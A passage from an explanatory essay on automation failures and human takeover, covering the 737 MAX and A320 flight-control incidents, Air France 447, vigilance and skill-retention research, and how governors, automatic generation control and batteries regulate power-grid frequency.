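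Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. When the United States cleared it to fly again in November 2020, the revised MCAS compared both angle-of-attack sensors and stayed off if they disagreed by more than 5.5 degrees. It could activate only once for each high reading, and its movement of the stabilizer was limited so that a pilot could always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### JetBlue 1230 and the recall of the A320

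On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), published by NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the board's records, puts the altitude loss at only about 100 feet and lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which attributed the drop to ELAC 2, one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers.

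Four weeks later, Airbus warned airlines that these computers were vulnerable when they ran a recent software version, L104. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. European regulators ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next passenger flight, and US regulators issued their own emergency order. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. For most of them, mechanics only had to reload the previous version, L103+. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by SIDC, a Belgian space-weather center.

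Airbus told the public that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. A high-energy particle can pass through a chip and flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. According to SIDC, Airbus engineers reached this explanation by testing possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruling out everything else. But there was no solar particle storm on the day of the incident. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation consultancy, found the radiation data unusually quiet, and noted that a storm on November 11–13, with much stronger radiation, had caused no known upsets. SIDC thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause.

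Rough arithmetic supports SIDC, which cites an estimate of about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November storm, when radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level. That suggests a normal rate of about 6 per hour per gigabyte, or one error per megabyte every 170 hours. If 6,000 aircraft each flew eight hours a day, a megabyte of similar memory on each would produce nearly 300 flipped bits a day across the fleet. The memory in a flight computer may be more or less sensitive than this, but bit flips don't require a storm. The absence of similar incidents during the November storm is also weak evidence against a particle strike, because six hours at ten times the normal rate expose an aircraft to no more radiation than 60 ordinary flying hours.

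Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus offer a different explanation. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault when control passes from one ELAC to the other. They cite French investigators, and BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* does say that the drop likely occurred during such a switchover. But that notice repeats preliminary information from the US authorities and gives no reason for the switchover. A flipped bit could have caused it, so both explanations may be right.

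It is unclear why a single flipped bit would have moved the elevators, since the monitor channel in each ELAC is supposed to catch such an error. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a safety-software engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, writes that his team stored three copies of every critical value as a further defense, so that the software could detect and restore a corrupted one. He guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check and that lacked this kind of protection. The NTSB, whose investigation remains open, has only listed the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment.

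### Redundancy, checking and override compared

| | Redundant sensors or computers | What checked the data | What the pilots could override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen, 1993 | Yes, and the data were correct | Checks could not help; the warning about surface speed came too late | Letting go of the stick would have removed their part of the oscillation |
| Qantas 72 | Three air data units | A comparison of all three, with a gap after 1.2 seconds | Nothing for about two seconds, then normal control |
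| 737 MAX, original MCAS | Two sensors, of which MCAS used one | No comparison before MCAS acted | Trim switches paused MCAS; cutout switches stopped it |
| JetBlue 1230 | Two main computers, each with two channels | A comparison between channels, which did not prevent the drop | They could disconnect the autopilot, but their sidesticks also worked through the ELACs |

All four aircraft had some redundancy, so a lack of sensors explains little of what went wrong. The 737 MAX carried a second sensor, and comparing the two readings could have prevented both crashes. The A330 did compare its sensors, and this worked for millions of hours until the errors came in a pattern its designers had not tested.

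The pilots' power to override explains the outcomes even less. The 737 crews had the most complete override and the most time to use it, yet only their passengers died. On Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230, the computers went back to normal within seconds, so the pilots did not have to find the cause to survive. A 737 crew had to recognize an unfamiliar fault among several false warnings, choose the right switches and then keep the speed low enough to turn the trim wheel by hand. In the Gripen, the right response was the opposite of a pilot's reflex. SHK notes that a pilot caught in such an oscillation can stop contributing to it only by releasing the stick, and the pilot over Stockholm had about two seconds to realize this.

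## What happens when automation hands control back to a person

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX relied on the pilots as the fallback. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published 35 years before the crashes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people tend to do badly in that role. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies wherever a person has to take over from a controller that has failed.

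### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible, leaving them the tasks that were too hard to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and must also cope with the designer's own mistakes.

Operators lose practice while automation runs the plant. When experienced operators move a plant to a new output level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. When novices do it, the output swings around the target. Experts and novices differ in the gain and timing of their adjustments, and Bainbridge says these refinements are especially likely to fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore cause the same swings on taking over, and may not be able to tell whether they come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge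 of the plant fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act before they have that picture.

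Operators can't monitor automation continuously, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and weighs more information, a person can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. People who approve the actions of AI systems now face the same difficulty.

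Automation usually hands control back when something has gone wrong with the process. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the Atlantic seabed almost two years later. The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The less experienced one was flying. Then ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

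| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds. The flying pilot was moving his sidestick almost from stop to stop sideways and raising the nose, which reached 11 degrees. |
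| 0:31 | The left display became correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The crew selected full thrust, and the flying pilot pulled the nose up. |
| 1:37 | The captain returned at about this time. The aircraft had peaked at about 38,000 feet and was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stopped. |
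| About 2:12 | The flying pilot pushed the nose down, and the stall warning started again. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The initial fault made the left speed display wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. But without normal law's stall protection, a pull on the stick that would have been safe a minute earlier could now stall the aircraft. The flying pilot's large sideways stick movements resemble the over-correction Bainbridge predicted, although he was also flying in turbulence under a control law that pilots rarely use. As he kept pulling back, the horizontal stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there.

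The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. In the deep stall, air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell that low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the right response, raised the measured speed and brought the warning back. Nobody knows whether this influenced the flying pilot, but it could have made the right response seem wrong.

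The situation was hard for the pilots to recognize. At the last recorded values, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute (about 108 knots) and moving forward over the sea at 107 knots, so its path pointed about 45 degrees downward. The nose pointed 16 degrees upward, so the angle of attack was about 61 degrees, ignoring the wind. The pilots had no direct display of that angle. They could see that the nose was raised and the altitude was falling rapidly, and had to work out what the combination meant.

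According to the BEA, the crew didn't connect the lost airspeed readings with the right procedure, made inputs that destabilized the aircraft, and never diagnosed the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots didn't mention it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that Airbus and Air France already knew the airspeed probes had deficiencies. Work to replace them had begun two days before the crash, and the European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory.

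The three pilots were experienced, with about 11,000, 6,500 and 2,900 flying hours. The flying pilot had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months earlier, but neither copilot had practiced the procedure at high altitude, where an aircraft is more sensitive to the controls and closer to a stall.

Flight 447 fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but a single accident can't show how often crews lose control after a handback. Other crews flying the same family of aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Experiments better show which of her premises hold generally.

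### Watching for rare events

Research on long watches began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer their patrols went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter for designers of military vehicles, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later studies of many other tasks found that at least half of the final loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

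Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. One possibility is that people become worse at telling a signal from a harmless event. Another is that they become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity,

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a person at first reports 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of harmless events, so *d*′ is about 2. An hour later the figures are 69 and 7 percent. The miss rate has nearly doubled, from 16 to 31 percent, yet *d*′ is still about 2. The person can tell the difference as well as before but now demands stronger evidence. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 16 percent, *d*′ would have fallen to about 1.5.

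*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch, traces the disagreement over the cause to 1963. That year, one team argued that people become more cautious about reporting signals, and another argued that they become less able to detect them. The review gives weight to a simpler possibility, that people look away or think about something else. They then report fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms, which researchers can easily mistake for caution or lost sensitivity.

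The remedies are less disputed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, but that urging people to pay attention did nothing. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Operators usually have other work to do while monitoring an automated system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simple flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine sometimes missed. Over four half-hour sessions, the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about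 20 minutes, participants in the constant groups were much worse at catching the misses than those whose routine varied in reliability.

When watching the system was the only task, however, people caught the misses very efficiently and reliability made no difference, so boredom can't explain the result. People with several tasks seem to have given less attention to the one the automation was handling, which is sensible as long as the automation works. Complacency also appeared at both levels of constant reliability, so even a mediocre monitor may encourage it if the monitor is predictable.

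### Taking over, and the skills that fade

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, until the program failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide on their own. People who had kept more control during normal operation lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

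Endsley and Kaber reported a similar trade-off in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested 30 participants on a more demanding control task. Performance improved when the computer carried out the actions, but when the computer failed, people recovered less well than if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, supports the general pattern. It ranked automated systems by how much of the job they did, from gathering information through analyzing it to choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but operators were less aware of the situation and performed worse after a failure. These losses seemed most likely once the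 automation chose the action instead of only analyzing information.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubt that designers can rely on that boundary everywhere. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave too unpredictably for designers to deduce how operators will perform from experiments like these. The pattern is better treated as a warning of a problem to test for than as a formula for dividing work between operators and automation.

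In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined how years of automation affect a professional's skills, which none of the evidence above measures. They put 16 active airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two of the pilots said they ever practiced with the autopilot and all its guidance switched off, yet the group's hand-flying was mostly intact. On the arrival, for instance, the pilots never left the assigned course under autopilot, and they left it on only one of 48 assignments without any automatic help.

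The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally handles navigation and asked them to use radio beacons and paper charts. Nearly all remembered how to tune the equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterward. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error of this kind.

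The researchers then made every airspeed display in the cockpit show a false speed, much as ice had done on Air France 447, and disabled the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was, but 15 still followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, which the pilot flying Air France 447 had not done. Only five added thrust.

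Bainbridge expected hand skills to fade, but in these pilots they held up better than the ability to work out what was happening. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time under autopilot and 7 percent when flying entirely by hand, and those whose minds wandered more set off the stall warning more often (a correlation of 0.76). With 16 pilots and no comparison group, the study can't establish that automation caused the weaknesses, or that attentive monitoring would prevent them. Some pilots may be less attentive whatever equipment they use.

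### Hollnagel and Dekker's objection

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating problems like these as human defects. They say engineers have long compared people with machines on terms that favor machines, and have treated variability in human performance as a fault to remove through training, procedures, design or automation. But designers never fully know the conditions their systems will meet, and people make up for this by adapting. When hospitals introduced a new monitor for heart surgery, the anesthesia teams had to relabel channels and rearrange the display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

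On this view, when BEA listed what the Air France crew failed to do, it compared them with an ideal crew that knew the answer. Pilots who encountered MCAS without having heard of it had no suitable procedure to follow, so requiring them to follow procedures more strictly would not have saved them.

The objection is a good reason to ask, before blaming a crew, what they could see and what they had practiced. It does less damage to Bainbridge's argument, because she also blamed designers and thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and don't measure how often improvisation helps or harms. Human variability led the Qantas 72 captain to distrust his own display, but it also led to the nose-up inputs on Air France 447. Designers can influence whether people have the time and information to adapt well.

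Leaving people part of the work during normal operation may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the participant made the final decision to fire. Participants responded faster to a separate monitoring task with this division of work than when the computer did everything. They tracked targets worst when they did everything by hand.

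In partially automated driving, the car steers and the driver mostly watches. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, while others found a workload similar to manual driving. The label "partial" is therefore a poor guide by itself to how engaged a person will be. A driver who only has to intervene occasionally has much less reason to follow events than someone who must make a decision each time.

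### What a human fallback needs

The person needs enough time to notice the failure, understand it and act before the process becomes unrecoverable. Designers should measure how long these steps take with people who aren't expecting the fault. Bainbridge suggests matching the response to the time available. If the process can be put in a safe state at little expense, the automation should do that by itself. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can take over. If it fails within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

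In the difficult cases in between, people can gain time with a response so well rehearsed that it needs no diagnosis. On Air France 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. That was probably enough time for the crew to set a known pitch and thrust from memory, as the unreliable-airspeed procedure called for, but not to work out from scratch what had failed.

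Automation can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so Bainbridge wanted automatic controllers to report unusual corrections and to fail obviously. On China Airlines flight 006, the autopilot held the wings level after an engine lost power, while the aircraft slowed until the crew could no longer control it easily. A person taking over needs to know what the automation was doing, what it has stopped doing and which readings are still reliable. After Air France 447, BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the crew the quantity that defined their problem. However, Bainbridge suspected that people might learn less about a process if its display were so clear that they never had to think about it.

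Simulated failures could also keep operators alert while they monitor. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that people detect more failures when the automation's reliability varies. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making real automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulated failures that can't affect the process would avoid some of that loss of trust.

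Regulators already require pilots to practice some flying skills. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) describes annual proficiency checks and, since 2019, mandatory training in recovering from upsets such as stalls. Leonidov notes that the rules don't require regular manual flying between checks. He counted 73 cases of loss of control between 2010 and 2024 and linked 41 of them to weak manual flying, late recognition or wrong inputs. His count can't show which kind of practice would have helped, because it groups manual skills with diagnosis, and Casner and colleagues found that the two fade differently.

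How often pilots need to practice is also uncertain. Leonidov uses a forgetting curve, *R*(*t*) = *R*(0)*e*^(−λ*t*), in which skill *R* declines over time *t* at a rate λ. He assumes that cognitive skills fall by 30 percent in four months, which would put a pilot below the 80 percent threshold he sets after about two and a half months. But he attributes the 30 percent to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and did not measure how fast skills fade.

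What pilots practice may matter more than how often they practice. In the 747 study, pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies using failures that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't, and letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift where that is safe. Operators have to get the rest of their practice in simulators, so the automation that fails least often may need the most spending on training.

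## Grid frequency: how automatic control replaced the operator

Bainbridge advised designers to automate the response to any failure that develops within seconds and to let people handle those that allow several minutes. Losing a large power station requires both kinds of response. The fall in frequency has to be stopped within seconds, but operators then have minutes to restore it and longer to prepare for the next loss. Governors have provided the fast response since the early days of electric power. Operators restored the frequency using meters and telephones until automatic controllers took over most of that work in the middle of the twentieth century.

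### Why frequency falls when a generator fails

Most electricity still comes from heavy rotors that spin in step with the alternating current they produce. On a 50-hertz (Hz) grid, the current completes 50 cycles a second, and if the rotors slow by 1 percent, the frequency drops to 49.5 Hz. Wires can't store power, so when customers use more than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the rotors' energy of motion, and they slow down. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a guide by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, compares this to braking a spinning bicycle wheel.

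A rotor's stored energy is *E* = ½*I*ω², where *I* is its moment of inertia and ω its speed. A power shortfall *P* drains this energy, so the speed falls at a rate of ω*P*/(2*E*). Frequency falls in proportion:

rate of change of frequency = *f* × *P* / (2*E*),

where *f* is the frequency and *E* now covers every machine spinning in step with the grid. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses a 1,000-megawatt (MW) power station and the remaining machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds. The frequency starts to fall at

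50 × 1,000 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second.

At that rate it would take 9.6 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, the point at which automatic devices in Britain start to disconnect customers.

The real fall would be slower, because many motors draw less power as they slow down. Iowa State University's lecture notes *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)* suggest that total demand drops by roughly 1 percent for every 1 percent drop in frequency. If the grid in the example had 40,000 MW of demand, the frequency would take about half a minute to reach 48.8 Hz and would level off just below it. That is still too little time for an operator to notice the meter, find out what has failed and telephone another power station.

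### Meters, telephones and Warren's clocks

Governors on the turbines could respond in time, but like Watt's they left a small lasting error, or offset, which the operator had to remove. Typically, an operator at a lead station watched a frequency meter and adjusted the set point of the station's governors. When the station neared its limits, the operator telephoned other stations and asked them to raise or lower their output. The operator thus supplied the accumulated-error correction that Minorsky had described for ships. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025) also lists mechanical devices and hand-drawn charts among the operators' tools.

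The operators' meters were not very accurate. Henry Warren, a Massachusetts engineer who wanted to sell electric clocks, discovered this in about 1915, when he connected a clock to Boston Edison's supply and it lost 10 to 15 minutes a day. According to IEEE Spectrum, he telephoned the power station and said its frequency was about half a cycle off. The staff replied that their instruments were correct. But an error of half a cycle in 60 makes a clock lose 12 minutes a day, which matches what Warren had seen.

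On October 23, 1916, Warren's master clock went into service at the company's L Street station. A pendulum drove the black hand on its dial, and a motor that turned in step with the station's current drove the gold one. The hands moved together when the average frequency was right. The gold hand fell further behind for as long as the frequency stayed low, so the clock showed the accumulated error. A frequency only 0.02 Hz too low, which an operator could easily overlook on a meter, would put the gold hand 1.2 seconds behind after an hour.

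Warren had expected the switchboard staff to observe the clock for a while before relying on it. Ashland Historical Society's *The Master of Time* quotes his recollection that they wanted to try it and began steering the frequency by it at once. Power companies also had a commercial reason to adopt the clock, because accurate frequency let them sell current to household clocks. Warren estimated in 1937 that 100,000 such clocks could earn a company $75,000. His company's master clocks regulated more than 95 percent of US power lines until the late 1940s.

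Operators still ran the control loop, but the clock gave them a better measurement, and different companies could now hold the same frequency closely enough to connect their lines. Connecting let them share reserve capacity, whereas an isolated utility needs enough of its own to replace its largest generator. The same loss of generation also lowers the frequency less on a larger grid. By NERC's figures, losing 1,000 MW lowers it by about 0.15 Hz in Texas, which has its own grid, and by about 0.05 Hz on the much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America.

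Connecting utilities made the operators' work harder. All of them now saw the same frequency, so a low reading no longer showed whose generation had fallen short. If every operator responded, their combined correction would overshoot. If one utility made all the corrections, its power would flow across the connecting lines to the others, whether or not they had agreed to buy it. In their master's thesis, *The Standardization of Frequencies in Power Systems by Automatic Control*, Nunley and Patterson (1932) described the operators' "constant vigil" over their instruments and proposed a device to relieve them of it. They thought none of the automatic devices then under development was ready for sale.

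### How governors share a sudden loss

The automatic system that eventually emerged works in layers, and the fastest layer depends least on communication. Governors act first, starting within a few seconds, and each needs to measure only the speed of its own machine.

A governor's droop is the fall in frequency, as a percentage, that would move its generator from no output to full output. With 4 percent droop on a 50 Hz grid, that takes a fall of 2 Hz. A fall of 0.2 Hz is a tenth of this, so a 500 MW unit adds a tenth of its capacity:

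500 × (0.2/50)/0.04 = 50 MW.

Twenty such units would together replace the 1,000 MW lost in the earlier example, and the frequency would settle at about 49.8 Hz.

Engineers had listed the offset, or droop, among the faults of Watt's governor, but it is useful on a grid. Without droop, if the governors of two generators measured the speed slightly differently, the one with the lower reading would keep adding power and the other would keep cutting it, until one generator ran at full output and the other at none. With droop, a small disagreement between the governors causes only a small difference in output, and hundreds of generators can each make up part of a loss in supply without exchanging any messages.

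NERC describes a case in Texas in which the grid lost 759 MW and the frequency settled 0.118 Hz lower. Motors and other equipment slowed down, which reduced demand by about 178 MW. Governors supplied the other 581 MW by raising the output of generators that had spare capacity. A generator already running at its maximum can't help, however sensitive its governor is. Governors also don't respond to frequency errors within a small range, called the deadband, so that they don't react to every small change in demand.

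### Automatic generation control

Once governors have stopped the fall, some controller has to bring the frequency back to its set point and decide which generators should do the work. Automatic generation control (AGC) does this over the next several minutes. It relies on a quantity called area control error, which each area of a connected grid calculates for itself:

area control error = (actual export − scheduled export) + *b* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

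Exports are in megawatts, and imports count as negative exports. The factor *b*, the frequency bias, is an estimate of how much power the area's generators and motors contribute for each hertz that the frequency falls. (NERC's own formula gives *b* a negative sign and adds corrections for faulty meters.)

Suppose a 60 Hz grid has two areas that plan to exchange no power. Area A responds with 1,000 MW per hertz and area B with 3,000. A 400 MW generator fails in area A. Together they respond with 4,000 MW per hertz, so the frequency settles at 59.9 Hz. Area B contributes 300 MW of the response, which flows into area A.

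| | Area A, which lost the generator | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Export compared with schedule | −300 MW | +300 MW |
| *b* × frequency error | −100 MW | −300 MW |
| Area control error | −400 MW | 0 |

Area A's controller now raises generation by the 400 MW the area lost, while area B's controller does nothing. As the frequency recovers, area B's governors withdraw the 300 MW they added.

Area B's controller would respond wrongly if it used only one half of the formula. Using frequency alone, it would raise generation and keep exporting power that area B had not agreed to sell. Using exports alone, it would cut generation by 300 MW and withdraw support from the neighboring area when that area most needed it.

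The rule that each area corrects its own imbalance is closely associated with Nathan Cohn, who worked for the instrument maker Leeds & Northrup for 48 years. Wild (1941), in *Methods of system control in a large interconnection*, had already described automatic controllers that combined power flows with a frequency bias. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control*, credits Cohn and R. Brandt with reaching the full scheme independently and dates its successful use from the late 1940s.

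The rule suited the way North America's grid had grown. *Biography of a Technology*, a history of the grid, describes it as a single machine with many independent owners, built by joining systems without an overall plan. AGC let those owners cooperate without putting one of them in charge. Each area needs only the frequency, its own schedule and the readings from the meters on its borders, provided that neighbors use the same meter for each line they share.

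The frequency bias is hard to get right because an area's actual response changes with the season and with which generators are running. If area B set *b* at 2,500 instead of 3,000, it would calculate an error of +50 MW and withdraw that much help too early. Engineers therefore prefer to set the bias too high rather than too low, and Simpson-Porco's analysis supports this practice, with some caveats.

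AGC is deliberately slow. Control centers typically collect readings every two to six seconds, and signals then have to travel to power stations, where engineers can predict only roughly how the turbines will respond. A strong correction based on late information would cause hunting. AGC mostly avoids this by accumulating the error gradually, with time constants that Simpson-Porco puts at 30 to 200 seconds, so that the governors settle before AGC has much effect.

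Engineers relied on this separation for about 70 years before anyone proved that it worked, just as they used Watt's governor long before there was a theory of it. Simpson-Porco and Monshizadeh (2021), in *On Stability of Automatic Generation Control*, showed that the whole grid settles if every area's controller is slow enough, whatever biases the areas use and without any coordination between them. Their simplified model leaves out deadbands and the power lost in transmission lines.

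### Load shedding

If governors can't stop the frequency from falling, relays in substations disconnect customers. Each underfrequency relay measures the local frequency and cuts off a block of demand that planners chose in advance, usually within a fraction of a second of the frequency reaching the relay's threshold. Robertson and Boston list these relays among the controls that utilities added after the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States.

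A governor adjusts a generator's output smoothly, but a relay can only disconnect its whole block of load. Disconnecting too large a block would turn a shortage into a surplus and send the frequency too high, so planners set several blocks to disconnect at successively lower frequencies. Some industrial customers agree by contract to be disconnected first.

Planners also set the thresholds well below the range that governors normally handle, because a false alarm cuts off people the grid could still have supplied. In Texas, the first relays act at 59.3 Hz. Texas RE, the region's reliability organization, lists a requirement that the grid stop a fall in frequency at or above that level within six seconds of losing 2,750 MW.

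### What operators still decide

Operators now do most of their work before anything fails. They or their planning departments schedule which power stations will run, agree on exchanges with neighbors and hold generating capacity in reserve. These decisions determine whether the automatic layers can work, since a governor can't raise the output of a generator already scheduled to run at its maximum. During the day, operators start extra units or buy power so that AGC always has room to move generation up or down. Computers also help, and according to Cohn and colleagues, utilities were using them by 1965 to forecast demand, calculate reserves and find the cheapest way to divide output among generators.

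Operators can also order load shedding themselves when they see a shortage that reserves won't cover. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists such orders as being in force for 70.5 hours in 2021, all during one winter storm, and for less than half an hour in 2024.

Restoring a grid after a blackout still depends heavily on people. Operators start a few generators that need no outside power, connect some customers, and then gradually add more of both. Frequency is much harder to hold on such a small system. If its machines store only 1,000 megawatt-seconds, connecting 20 MW of demand makes the frequency fall at 50 × 20/(2 × 1,000) = 0.5 Hz per second, four times as fast as the loss of 1,000 MW in the earlier example. Operators therefore have to reconnect customers in small steps and know which generators have working governors.

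The layers also make it easier for operators to take over from AGC than it was for the crew of Air France 447 to take over from the autopilot. If AGC stops working, governors still hold the frequency near its set point, so operators have minutes to understand the problem. They can adjust generation by hand for a while, though more slowly and less accurately than AGC. They could not take over from the governors if those failed across the grid.

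### Batteries in the fastest layer

A battery supplies power through an inverter rather than a rotor connected to the grid. The inverter is an electronic device that measures the frequency and can change the battery's output in a fraction of a second. In the earlier example, 500 MW of batteries responding almost at once would halve the shortfall, so the frequency would fall at about 0.06 Hz per second instead of 0.125, giving turbines more time to respond. Batteries often sit partly charged, so they can either supply power or absorb it.

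Texas has gone furthest in using batteries to regulate frequency. ESS News' *Batteries are stabilizing the Texas power grid* (2025) reports NERC's finding that batteries supplied all the frequency-regulation capacity in several events in 2024, and routinely more than 70 percent during disturbances. These shares cover the services that grid operators arrange; the inertia of spinning machines still slows falls in frequency. NERC rated frequency response as improving in both Texas and the western grid, where most of the batteries are, but called this initial evidence. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's 2026 report, batteries continued to provide rapid response in 2025 as their numbers grew.

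*Impact of BESS on WECC Frequency Events* (Miremadi, 2026) shows how different power sources now share the work of responding to frequency drops. On April 10, 2025, the western grid's frequency fell far enough to trigger a response. The table gives the extra power that two groups of areas sent to the rest of the grid. The first group has inverter-based sources, including batteries, and the second relies on thermal and hydroelectric plants.

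| Seconds after the frequency left the deadband | Five areas with inverter-based sources | Eight areas with thermal and hydro plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 MW | 107 MW |
| 8 | 269 MW | 94 MW |
| 20 | 163 MW | 198 MW |
| 32 | 88 MW | 334 MW |
| 52 | 67 MW | 359 MW |

The inverter-based areas supplied nearly three quarters of the power at 8 seconds, and the turbines supplied most of it after 20. Four of the five inverter-based areas failed NERC's compliance measure for the event, while all eight other areas passed. The measure averages each area's response from 20 to 52 seconds after the disturbance, when most of the power came from turbines. Miremadi works for California's grid operator, which has many batteries and so a stake in changing the rule, but the figures support the complaint. The standard's stated purpose includes stopping the fall in frequency, and the measure begins after the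 fall has stopped. NERC was reviewing the standard in early 2026.

The speed of batteries brings its own risks. Spinning machines resist a change in frequency because of their mass, while a battery responds according to its software. Faulty or badly chosen settings can make many inverters disconnect at once. NERC also warns that very fast devices can interact and push in opposite directions. Engineers therefore have to check a battery's settings against the rest of the grid, as they have to match a governor to its engine.

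## Alarms and protective devices that failed on power grids

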